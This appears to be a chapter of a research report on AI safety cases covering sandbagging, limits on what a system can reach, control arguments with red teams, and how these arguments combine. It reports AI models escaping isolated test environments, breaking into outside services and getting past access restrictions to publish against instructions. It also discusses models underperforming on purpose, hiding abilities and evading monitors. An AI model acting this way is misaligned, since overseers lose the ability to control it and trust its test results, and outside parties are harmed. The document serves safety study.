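Reinforcement learning gives a sandbagging model more influence over its own training. If the model never makes a good attempt, training has nothing to reinforce. Jang and colleagues trained models to hold back in this way on tasks in biology and AI research. Several kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning while performing normally on other tasks. In one experiment, a model passed about 65 per cent of coding tests normally and about 20 per cent when sandbagging, and reinforcement learning did not close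 the gap. It was much more effective on models that the researchers had only told to underperform. In a similar coding experiment, one of these returned to its normal performance within 100 training steps.

Training on correct examples worked where reinforcement learning had failed. On the coding tests, the most resistant model returned to its normal performance after about 100 steps of this training. The examples came from a smaller model, and Jang and colleagues had kept only the good ones. This suggests that the second premise may be stricter than necessary, because a weaker source can sometimes provide examples good enough to stop the underperformance. But people still had to know which examples were good, and a smaller model could sometimes do these tasks.

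The most reliable remedy is therefore available for tasks that people or trusted models can already do. For tasks beyond their abilities, where an undetected danger might be greatest, evaluators may have to rely on reinforcement learning, which a sandbagging model is more likely to resist successfully.

### From trained sandbaggers to real ones

In all these experiments on removing sandbagging, researchers had trained or told the models to underperform. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might be easier to deal with. Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers had a built-in habit, so they didn't have to work out when or how to underperform. A model without that habit might have to, and its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. It might also represent its own deception more clearly, which would make the deception easier for probes to detect. Taylor and colleagues think that current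 models would probably not get past basic monitoring unless someone had trained them to.

There are also reasons to expect a real schemer to be harder to deal with than a password-locked model, which just follows a habit. A schemer could adapt to whatever the evaluators tried. It might perform well when it suspected it was in training and underperform again later. Training might remove a superficial habit quite easily but have less effect on behaviour that follows from the model's goals.

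Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that results from one kind of sandbagging may not apply to another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to restore performance by adjusting a model's internal activity to match that of an honest model. On eleven password-locked models, it recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the hidden performance. An adjustment derived from school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But sandbagging that came from instructions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different pattern of internal activity. Sandbagging that arose from a model's own goals might produce yet another, and nobody has a confirmed example to study.

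A technique can also succeed for a reason that would not apply to a real schemer. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some models instructed to sandbag stopped doing so after training because they had become worse at following those instructions in general, not because they had become averse to sandbagging. A schemer would have its own reasons to underperform and would not need the instructions.

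Even if the results do carry over, they are too few to support a strong safety case. In the invented example, the chance of danger falls to 0.1 per cent only if dangerous models score low after elicitation less than 0.4 per cent of the time. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to succeed with nearly 800 different sandbagging models in a row. The main auditing game had only two, and a method that worked on just 22 per cent of sandbagging models would still succeed with both 5 per cent of the time.

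The best reply to the sandbagging objection also depends on how the model became misaligned. If someone trained it to underperform, there may be no reasoning for a monitor to find, but experiments on password-locked models resemble this case fairly closely. If it plans to underperform in pursuit of its own goals, a monitor may detect the plan, but those experiments are weaker evidence that training would restore its full performance. A developer who uses both monitoring and training can cover both cases reasonably well. The remaining case is a model that adapts to its training and whose reasoning a monitor can't see. To rule that out, the developer would again have to argue about which kinds of misaligned model are likely to arise.

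## Limiting what a system can reach

A developer who can't be sure how much a model could do still controls which tools and connections it has. A model running on a computer with no connection to anything else can't steal from a bank, however good it is at hacking. The developer can therefore argue that the system lacks the means to cause the unacceptable outcome, whatever its abilities and goals.

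### Ability and opportunity

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call these means affordances. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that a system has in its environment, such as access to the internet. They use the idea to separate three things that people might mean by what a system can do:

- Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do if it had any affordances it needed.
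- Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to obtain more.

For example, GPT-4 might not have been able to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it could have found an online calculator. Six-digit addition was then a reachable capability but not a contextual one. Extra affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged.

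A safety case has to limit a system's reachable capabilities, which include those it could gain by changing its situation. A list of the tools a model has today describes only its contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do in its current situation. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only communicate with researchers through a terminal. It can do very little at first, but if it is persuasive enough, it might talk the researchers into connecting it to the internet.

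Ability and affordances are separate in principle, since a developer can isolate a very capable model. But Sharkey and colleagues expect highly capable systems to have more affordances too, because thieves have more reason to steal them and the systems are better able to copy themselves elsewhere. Limits on affordances are therefore most likely to fail for the most capable models, where they are most needed.

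### Kinds of limit

Developers can withhold many kinds of affordance, and each limit leaves something open.

| Limit on | What the developer withholds | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Software or machinery the task doesn't need | Using the permitted tools for another purpose |
| Permissions | The right to change, delete or publish things | Influencing a person who has that right |
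| Network | Connections to all but a few approved addresses | Harm through those addresses, or through work that people take out |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys to other systems | Harm within the systems it can already use |
| Money | The means to pay for servers, services or labour | Relying on free services or a user's generosity |
| Running time | Work beyond a fixed period | Spreading a plan over many short tasks |
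| Copies | More than a set number running at once | Doing a lot with a few fast copies |
| Memory | Records that last from one task to the next | Influence through results that people keep |

These limits depend on one another. If each task is limited to an hour but 1,000 copies can run at once, they can do 1,000 hours of work in that hour, or about six weeks of continuous work. One affordance may also give a system others. In an example from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could then allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

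A system's memory affects its abilities as well as its opportunities. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's prompts and the documents it can look up as part of the system, because it can learn from them while it is running. A model that knows little about attacking computers might learn how from a manual. Limiting what a system can read and remember therefore also helps keep earlier test results valid.

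### The argument from withheld means

The argument has three premises:

1. Every harm route to the unacceptable outcome requires at least one affordance from a certain list.
2. The developer has withheld every affordance on the list.
3. The system cannot obtain any of them.

The chance of the outcome is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A developer who is 99 per cent sure of each of the three premises can only claim a limit of 3 per cent, thirty times the 0.1 per cent that Clymer and colleagues use as an example threshold.

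The first premise still requires listing every route to harm, but strict limits shorten the list. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It can affect the world only through the results it sends back or by escaping. They divide the possible harm into false research, malicious code hidden in the results, and escape. The list could still be incomplete, but this is much less likely than for an agent that can use the whole internet.

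The second premise is a factual claim about how the computers are set up. Engineers can check it without knowing anything about the model's goals, which makes it the most attractive part of the argument. It is also easy to get wrong, as several companies discovered in 2026.

The third premise, that the model could not get through the barrier if it tried or persuade anyone to open it, is itself an inability claim. Balesni and colleagues warn that arguing from missing affordances becomes harder as systems grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system might acquire them without its deployer intending it to. To support the premise, the developer has to test the model's skill at hacking and persuasion. Elicitation and sandbagging therefore matter again, even though the argument seemed not to depend on the model's abilities.

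Still, this claim is narrower than the claim that a model could do no harm with any resources. The developer chooses the barrier and can repeatedly attack and repair it. But models are improving quickly at computer security, the skill most useful for getting through. People can also give a system more access, and better engineering doesn't remove that weakness. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends that developers account for advanced systems manipulating poorly informed users into doing so, and a user who shares the system's aims could do it without being manipulated.

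Because the barrier is a safeguard, the argument is also partly a control argument.

### A coding agent with and without access

An AI company might use a coding agent to maintain a popular program. The company worries that the agent could copy its own weights to an outside server, or plant a serious security flaw that reaches the program's users. If the agent isn't allowed to publish code, a person reviews its work and decides whether to release it. The table shows what would have to happen in each case.

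| Network access | Right to publish | For the weights to leave | For a planted flaw to reach users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | The agent gets out of its isolated environment | A reviewer misses the flaw |
| No | Yes | The agent gets out, or its published code helps it | The agent publishes the flaw |
| Yes | No | The agent gets hold of the weights | A reviewer misses the flaw, or the agent gains the right to publish |
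| Yes | Yes | The agent gets hold of the weights | The agent publishes the flaw |

Denying an AI agent network access is a good defence against its weights leaking, if the isolation works. It does not stop the agent from planting a flaw in code it is allowed to publish. Allowing the agent to publish also weakens the isolation, because the published code runs on users' computers, which are usually online.

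Even without either form of access, the agent can plant a flaw in a program it writes, and the reviewer may miss it. This requires only the ability to write code, which the company can't take away without making the agent useless. The first premise is therefore false for the planted flaw. The company would have to argue that the agent isn't skilled enough to hide a flaw, or that its reviewers would find it.

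*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar but harmless case from that year. An OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published its entry on GitHub.

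OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The entry described a faster way to train a small model, which harmed nobody. If the AI had published something dangerous, closing the entry would have been too late.

### When no single action can do much harm

Developers don't always have to withhold every means of causing harm. They can instead try to create a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of actions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues express this as a condition that

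ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the number of decisions before retraining corrects the system. If one decision can cost at most $1,000 and the developer retrains the system after every 100 decisions, at most $100,000 is at risk between corrections.

In their example, the agent in the sealed datacentre works for a fixed period of perhaps 12 hours, doing research that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model discusses ideas with the researchers but can't run any code.

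Buhl and colleagues then compare the number of bad actions the agent would need to take to sabotage the research with the number it is likely to take. Bad actions include faking data and running a misleading experiment. They hope to keep the likely number low by training the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner and training rewards honest arguments. This training continues while the agent is in use.

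If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, a run contains one bad action on average. If sabotage requires at least ten bad actions, the chance that a run contains that many is about one in nine million.

However, a scheming agent would not spread its bad actions at random. It could behave perfectly for 99 runs and take 100 bad actions in the next, and its average would still be 0.1 per cent. The limit on bad actions therefore has to hold within every run. Buhl and colleagues do treat each remaining error as though a highly competent opponent had chosen it.

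Buhl and colleagues' argument is not pathway-agnostic, because the limit on bad actions comes from training the agent to be honest. But the low-stakes setting greatly reduces what the developer has to show about alignment. The developer only has to show that the agent rarely misbehaves, whereas an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one action must never choose to. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques are good enough to support even this weaker claim. They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings.

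Harm that builds up slowly over many runs needs separate treatment. An agent that took one bad action per 12-hour run would take ten in only five days, and their effects could add up. Resetting the datacentre erases whatever the agent left there, but not what the researchers have learned from its papers. Buhl and colleagues worry about sabotage through statements that are misleading but not false, which debate might not catch. They add that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, since copies of the same model may make the same choices.

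OpenAI reports a version of this problem within single long tasks, where each of a model's steps can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved. The developer therefore needs to limit the total damage over months as well as the damage from one action, perhaps by restricting how many decisions depend on one model's work and having other people repeat some of it.

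### Limits that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The third premise was false here because the models obtained internet access that OpenAI had withheld.

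In several other cases, the second premise was false. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the models they had no internet access when they did. OpenAI reports that the fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, which the model could reach. Anthropic's test machines were also online when they should not have been. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress, says a Meta model broke into another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly.

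The TechRadar piece also mentions a breach in May by Google's Gemini, which Google took about four months to confirm. The piece counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that the four companies disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party. Nobody has published how many tests the companies ran in that time, so these figures don't give a failure rate. But they show that a developer can't take the second premise for granted, since these companies had strong reasons to get it right and employ some of the people best able to do so.

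These incidents are much weaker evidence about the models' goals, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company by mistake. But if the test machines had really been offline, the company would have been safe whether the model was misaligned or just mistaken about where it was.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI responded in August by further restricting network access and reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when no task needs them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). It also built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise browsing and using applications without touching real sites.

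On 20 September, a model in training got out of that offline environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused its frontier training, strengthened the containment and resumed on 1 October. The company said in a 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the policy will last until better safeguards justify wider access. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

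OpenAI said it is limiting what its models can reach partly because of the current state of alignment research, which doesn't yet let it be confident about what they would do. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's new standard, that a limit must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This standard combines the third premise with the worst-case assumption.

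To test that premise, OpenAI had teams of its most skilled models look for weaknesses. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors. The result therefore depends partly on somebody noticing an attempt. A misaligned model on the red team might also not report a flaw it found. Help Net Security describes containment as one of OpenAI's three safeguards, along with monitoring and alignment. Red-team tests like this one now form part of the safety cases that OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed.

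### The October 2026 practices

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published similar advice on 16 October. Their document, "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (A recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

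The first practice is to limit what an agent can reach. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should give agents only the access their tasks require, use each computing environment only once where possible, and allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should be especially careful about anything that would let an agent copy its weights or run a model without supervision. They should also test these limits with both people and AI systems before relying on them.

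The agencies don't expect the limits to be perfect. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their advice to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is close to telling operators to assume the second and third premises will sometimes be false. The remaining practices therefore deal mostly with detecting, stopping and reporting incidents. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop at which participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services. They wanted more work on withdrawing an agent's credentials.

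The limits in the first practice should work however an agent became misaligned, but the agencies' definition of an incident depends on the cause. They define a "control incident" as significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. According to National Law Review, they count actions as instructed if a trigger that someone planted in the model caused them. Two agents could therefore escape in the same way, and only one escape would count as a control incident. An operator may not know the cause for weeks, so it would be safer to report first and classify later.

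### What isolation costs

Isolation is expensive and delays research. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of its training and testing jobs were still on hold. Physically separating datacentres from the internet would cost even more. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says it would mean stationing research teams at datacentres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would be worth it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in the same article considered isolation harder than outsiders assume, but achievable.

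The offline copy of the web reduces this drawback. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most testing. However, a model that has only seen stored pages may behave differently on the real internet. It might also learn to tell stored pages from live ones, which would make test results harder to trust.

A larger problem is that these limits mostly end when the product is released. OpenAI trains many of its models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications for people. An argument based on withholding the internet in training does not bound what the same model can do once customers connect it to their email and bank accounts.

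Developers can often compromise by granting limited access. The coding agent might be able to reach a library of approved software but not the rest of the internet, and its access key might expire when its task ends. Each exception adds ways the agent could cause harm, which the developer has to examine, but a few narrow exceptions are far easier to check than open access.

Limiting what a system can reach works best when people can check its results before acting on them, as with the research paper from the sealed datacentre. It works badly for an assistant that sends messages and spends money on its user's behalf, because the assistant needs the same access to do its job as it would need to cause harm. Its developer therefore has to show that other safeguards would stop it from abusing that access.

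## Arguing that safeguards hold against a model that works against them

A developer who can't withhold the means to do harm from a model can still make a control argument, in which the developer argues that safeguards would stop even a capable and hostile model.

### The form of the argument

A control argument has four steps:

1. The developer decides which outcomes are unacceptable and assumes that the model will pursue its best strategy for causing them.
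2. The developer sets up a test that resembles the model's real work, with the safeguards running and harmless stand-ins for the outcomes.
3. A red team plays the part of the model and tries to bring those outcomes about.
4. If the red team almost always fails, the developer concludes that the real model would do no better.

A control argument, unlike an inability argument, can cover models that would be dangerous without safeguards. However, any weakness in the safeguards also weakens the safety case.

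Balesni and colleagues show the difference with an invented example. An AI agent prepares data for training other models and might corrupt it so that those models later misdirect payments. When the developer tells the agent to try this in a test without safeguards, it succeeds about half the time, which rules out an inability argument. With safeguards, automated checks miss 1 per cent of the attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5 per cent of the rest, so about 1.5 per cent go unnoticed. Half of those fail because the agent makes mistakes. That leaves a success rate of about 0.75 per cent, which Balesni and colleagues treat as acceptable for this harm. It would be far too high for a catastrophe with a limit of 0.1 per cent.

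The 0.75 per cent figure assumes that undetected attacks are no more competent than detected ones. If the most careful attacks are both the hardest to detect and the most likely to work, the true figure could be close to 1.5 per cent.

The developer in the example also promises to shut the agent down as soon as anyone catches it misbehaving, and to check all the data it has produced. A control argument needs a premise like this whenever the safeguards detect harm instead of blocking it. Checking afterwards may be enough for corrupted training data, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked.

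In 2024, Anthropic sketched three hypothetical safety cases, including a control argument, and acknowledged that none of them fully succeeded. It pointed out that a misaligned model might behave well indefinitely because it expects to be shut down otherwise. A control argument would hold for such a model just as well as for one with good goals, and the developer might never find out that the model was misaligned. Anthropic hoped, however, that a hostile model would be caught misbehaving.

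### Whether the red team is as able as the model

A red team's failure is only reassuring if the red team is at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model is. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate this, but they give four reasons why it may currently be true:

- The red team can learn from its failures, whereas a model that tries and fails will probably get caught.
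- The red team can read the company's security plans.
- The red team can use tools that the model doesn't have, such as a search engine.
- The red team can get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies control arguments to models that manipulate people. It suggests that developers could give the red team private information about the targets in the test.

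Some of these advantages may be smaller than they look. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that under some safeguards a failed attempt could go unnoticed for a long time, which would let the model keep trying. The agent in their example can read the company's code and internal messages, so it might also learn some of the security plans. A developer who trusts a weaker AI system because it failed tests of scheming ability is relying on an inability argument, which is open to doubt because the system may have sandbagged the tests.

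Clymer and colleagues think a red team could remain competitive with moderately capable systems, but perhaps not with systems whose work people can't reliably evaluate. Such systems might come up with plans the red team never considered. However, a model also has to do its job, so it can't use all its computing power to plan an attack, whereas a red team can spend weeks on a single plan. A model might therefore do superhuman work and still be worse than the red team at planning attacks, though Clymer and colleagues are unsure how far this argument extends.

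### Whether the red team tries hard enough

The people on a red team may also hold back, because finding a serious flaw could force their company to delay a product. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying them more for finding bigger flaws, giving them no shares in the company, and including outsiders such as government institutes.

The people who design the safeguards need different incentives, because the safeguards have to work against attacks that the red team hasn't thought of. Balesni and colleagues suggest linking the designers' pay to the number and severity of real incidents over several years. They also suggest giving the designers shares to tie them to the company's long-term interests, but that seems less helpful, since shares could equally reward an early release.

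Balesni and colleagues propose a procedure in which the red team says how the safeguards might fail and how to test this, the designers can object that the test is unfair, and a judge decides. If the safeguards fail, the designers improve them. The contest continues until the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. Balesni and colleagues note that nobody has tested this procedure extensively.

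Repeated contests make the final pass less convincing. Anthropic asks what developers should conclude if the red team wins one round, and the designers then change the safeguards and win every later round. The changes may have fixed the underlying weakness, or they may only block the particular attacks that the red team tried. If flawed safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of passing each round by luck, and the designers make only superficial changes between rounds, the chance of at least one pass in five rounds is about 41 per cent. A red team that had not taken part in the earlier rounds would give better evidence.

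### Whether the test is as hard as the real setting

The developer also learns little from the red team's failures if the test is easier for the safeguards than real use will be. The test should give the attacker at least as many good opportunities as real use will, and the work should be at least as confusing for whoever checks it, though the test need not look realistic.

Developers can test safeguards under harder conditions than those of real use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests giving the attacker extra resources or extra ways of reaching people, or running the test without some of the safeguards that protect the model's weights. If the safeguards in the test still hold, small differences between the test and the real setting should matter less.

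This is harder when the safeguards include people. The same paper suggests testing manipulation on human volunteers or AI systems that stand in for them. Volunteers know they are in an experiment, so they may be more suspicious than busy employees talking to a familiar assistant. An AI stand-in may respond quite differently from a person.

The developer also has to repeat the analysis for each kind of work the model does. Anthropic acknowledges that this could mean restricting the model to a few approved uses, which would cost the company revenue and might prevent some very beneficial uses. A general-purpose assistant has so many uses that its developer would have to treat very different tasks as a single setting. A success rate averaged over all of them could hide a few tasks where the safeguards work badly.

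### Whether the safeguards stay in force

A test result describes the safeguards as they were when tested. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers may become less careful after months of routine work. In their example, if reviewers came to miss 10 per cent of the attacks that reached them instead of 0.5 per cent, the attack success rate would rise from 0.75 to about 5.5 per cent, even if the model had not improved.

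The setting may also change, and the model may learn about the safeguards and adapt. Balesni and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, regular mock attacks to keep reviewers alert, and limits on what copies of the model can remember or tell one another about the safeguards. They also recommend keeping details of the safeguards secret, but outside experts can't properly review a safety case if they don't know how the safeguards work. Developers could reduce this problem by showing the details to a few trusted reviewers.

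*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests leaving a safety margin large enough to keep the total risk acceptable if conditions change. In the example above, the reviewers' inattention alone would require about a sevenfold margin.

The control argument would fail if someone stole the model, because the thief could run it without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues therefore say that security must match the most capable attackers likely to want the model, who may include nation-states and people inside the company.

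Anthropic writes that theft poses another problem, because passing a control test shows only that a model can't use dangerous abilities while the safeguards are running. A misaligned model could still have those abilities and hide them until it was confident that someone had stolen it. Anthropic concludes that a full safety case would probably need a separate way to rule out the most dangerous abilities, which means the developer would again need an inability argument.

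### When the model plays the attacker

In Balesni and colleagues' example, people design the attacks but the agent carries them out, after further training and instructions. This makes the test more realistic because the attacker has the agent's own strengths. But a misaligned model would benefit if its developer chose weak safeguards, so it would have a reason to attack them badly. A failed attack may therefore be deliberate, as may a low score on a test of ability.

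Evaluators could respond to sandbagging by training the model to attack as well as it can, which Anthropic calls "an especially challenging elicitation problem". The most reliable remedy for sandbagging is to train a model on correct examples, but here a correct example is an attack that defeats the safeguards. If the red team had plenty of those, the safeguards would already have failed the test. The red team could use attacks that worked against weaker safeguards, though what the model learned from them might not carry over to stronger ones. Evaluators can also use reinforcement learning, since they can usually tell whether a simulated attack succeeded, but a sandbagging model is more likely to resist this than to resist training on correct examples.

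Anthropic proposed a second reply, which is to create test situations that the model can't distinguish from real ones. The model then couldn't hold back only in tests. Researchers who discussed the proposal raised three objections.

The first objection is that evaluators have to tell the model to attack, or train it to, if they want to see its best attempt. The model will then know it is being tested, however realistic the situation looks, so the evaluators still have to deal with sandbagging. This seems right.

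Another objection is that real situations can far outnumber tests. If a model encounters 10,000 test situations and a million real ones, it can be 99 per cent sure that any given situation is real, even if they all look the same. Testing would still expose a model that attacked freely, but probably not one that attacked very rarely.

The third objection is that such situations may be impossible to produce in enough variety. Someone might ask the model to proofread an unpublished textbook, and nobody would write a textbook just for a test. Anthropic had raised much the same problem, and also found it hard to say how developers would check that the model couldn't tell tests from real use. A classifier trained to separate the two might rely on accidental differences that the model would never notice. Asking the model to tell them apart, without training it to do so, might miss differences that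 it could use.

Some of the disagreement comes from combining two kinds of test. In one, evaluators order the model to attack and measure how well it does, so it doesn't matter if the test looks fake. In the other, they give the model an opportunity to attack and see whether it does so without being asked, so the test must be realistic. Anthropic's sketch allows for both. The second kind measures the model's tendency to attack as well as its ability to, which makes it closer to evidence for an alignment argument.

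A third reply is to avoid relying on the model's effort. Developers could combine the model's best attacks with better scaffolding and the red team's own ideas, or have a human expert spend hours on every attempt. If the safeguards hold against an attacker that is clearly better than the model, it doesn't matter whether the model was holding back. Critics object that this would be slow and expensive, and that it might lead developers to reject safeguards that are good enough for the real model. Developers also can't tell whether the attacker is better without estimating what the model can do, and the model may have sandbagged the tests behind that estimate. The estimate can be less exact if the attacker is much better than the model, but that gap will shrink as models improve.

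### How strong a control argument can be

Supporters emphasise that control arguments don't require a theory of how training gives a model its goals. Developers can start testing safeguards now, and a failed test gives them something specific to fix. Clymer and colleagues consider control arguments moderately to strongly practical. They also rate the maximum strength of these arguments as "strong", meaning that such an argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level on its own. The reason, as with inability arguments, is that developers can demonstrate a wide margin of safety. Their example is GPT-4, which seemed far from able to copy its own weights out of its developer's servers.

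Critics replied that no control argument deserves that rating. One doubted that any of the arguments could by itself bring the risk low enough, even if society accepted a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. This critic considered any risk above 1 per cent unacceptable given the stakes. The critic also pointed out that a type of argument can look both practical and strong even when no single version is both. Developers can build simple safeguards today, but the safeguards that would justify a "strong" rating may not exist yet.

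The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Clymer and colleagues rated how strong an argument could ever become, not how strong it is now. Almost everyone would accept that a weak, isolated model is under control. But the margin of safety is widest for weak models, which need safeguards least. For a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards, the critics seem to be right about the present evidence.

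One reason is the time that testing takes. If an expert needed a working day for each of the 3,000 or so failed attempts required to support a limit of 0.1 per cent, the test would take one person about 12 years. The model could make the attempts much faster, but then the developer would have to trust it to try its hardest.

Control arguments can also leave a developer unsure what to do. Anthropic describes a company that has to delay a product because its monitoring isn't accurate enough, even though the company has essentially no concrete evidence that the model is dangerous. The delay follows from assuming that the model works against its safeguards, but the company's managers may find the delay hard to accept while competitors release similar models.

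### Why control weakens as models improve

Supporters and critics broadly agree that control arguments will become harder to make. Clymer and colleagues expect them to remain useful for longer than inability arguments, perhaps even for some systems that are superhuman as a group. But they expect monitoring to become difficult once AI systems do work that people can't easily evaluate. The red team would then be struggling to match the model while reviewers were losing the ability to check it.

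Developers can use better models to strengthen their safeguards too, so the balance won't necessarily shift towards the attacker. If defence improves as quickly as attack, a control argument could hold for a long time. However, developers would need evidence that the defending models were not working with the attacker, and would have to repeat the tests whenever either side improved.

A company may have to slow down to do that. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, partly to expand its monitoring coverage.

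More capable models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. The company describes alignment as its primary way of preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

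## Combining the arguments, and what developers' risk reports rest on

Every argument that bounds what a model can do has gaps, so developers usually combine several, hoping that one will hold if another is wrong.

### When a second argument helps

A developer might use two arguments to support the same claim, such as that a coding agent will not plant a serious flaw in its company's products. The claim then loses its support only if both arguments fail. The developer might instead use each argument for a different route to harm, such as an inability argument for biological weapons and a control argument for the theft of the model's weights. A single failure then leaves a route open, so the chances of failure add up.

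Supporting a claim with two arguments instead of one can make it much more reliable. If each argument fails about 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail about 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

But the failures may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has detected, which would break both arguments, and that each argument otherwise fails 3 per cent of the time. Each still fails about 5 per cent of the time overall, so neither looks any worse on its own. The chance that both fail is now

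0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 per cent, which is more than eight times the earlier figure. A developer who knows nothing about shared causes can't claim less than 5 per cent, because the two arguments might always fail together.

The table shows what the developer in this example would gain from further work.

| Change | Chance that every argument fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.09% |
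| Halve each argument's other failures, from 3% to 1.5% | 2.02% |
| Add a third argument like the first two, which the hidden ability also breaks | 2.00% |
| Add a third argument that fails 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons | 0.63% |

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the hidden ability, so improving the arguments in other respects barely reduces the risk. Adding an argument with different weaknesses reduces it far more, even if that argument is much weaker.

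### What can break several arguments at once

Hidden ability is probably the most important shared cause of failure. A model that is more capable than its tests suggest could do harm that the inability argument ruled out. It could also get through barriers that the developer tested against a weaker opponent, and outdo a red team that matched only its measured ability. This is true whether the tests missed the ability because of poor elicitation or because the model was sandbagging. Evidence of alignment isn't fully independent either, because a more capable model is better at hiding its goals.

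A route to harm that nobody listed can do similar damage, because the testers, engineers and red team often rely on the same analysis to decide what to test, block and attack. Commercial pressure can also weaken all three at once. A company rushing to launch a product may cut short its elicitation, loosen its limits on access and choose a less determined red team.

Developers can weaken some of these links by giving the work to separate teams or outsiders. This does little about hidden ability. Addressing that requires a safeguard that works about equally well against weak and strong models.

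### A three-part case for a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft of a combined case that includes such a safeguard. The case concerns RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

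The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products. Half of the allowed risk is for harm involving human malice, and the other half is split equally between mistakes and scheming, so the limit for scheming is 1 in 40,000. Barrett and colleagues leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases.

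Three arguments support the claim that scheming will not cause harm through the robots' software:

- The agent lacks the ability to sabotage the code covertly. RobotCorp takes this from Google DeepMind's scheming inability case.
- Automated checks and human reviewers will prevent or detect harmful code before it enters the product.
- Physical limits on the robot, which software can't override, will prevent harm even if bad code gets through.

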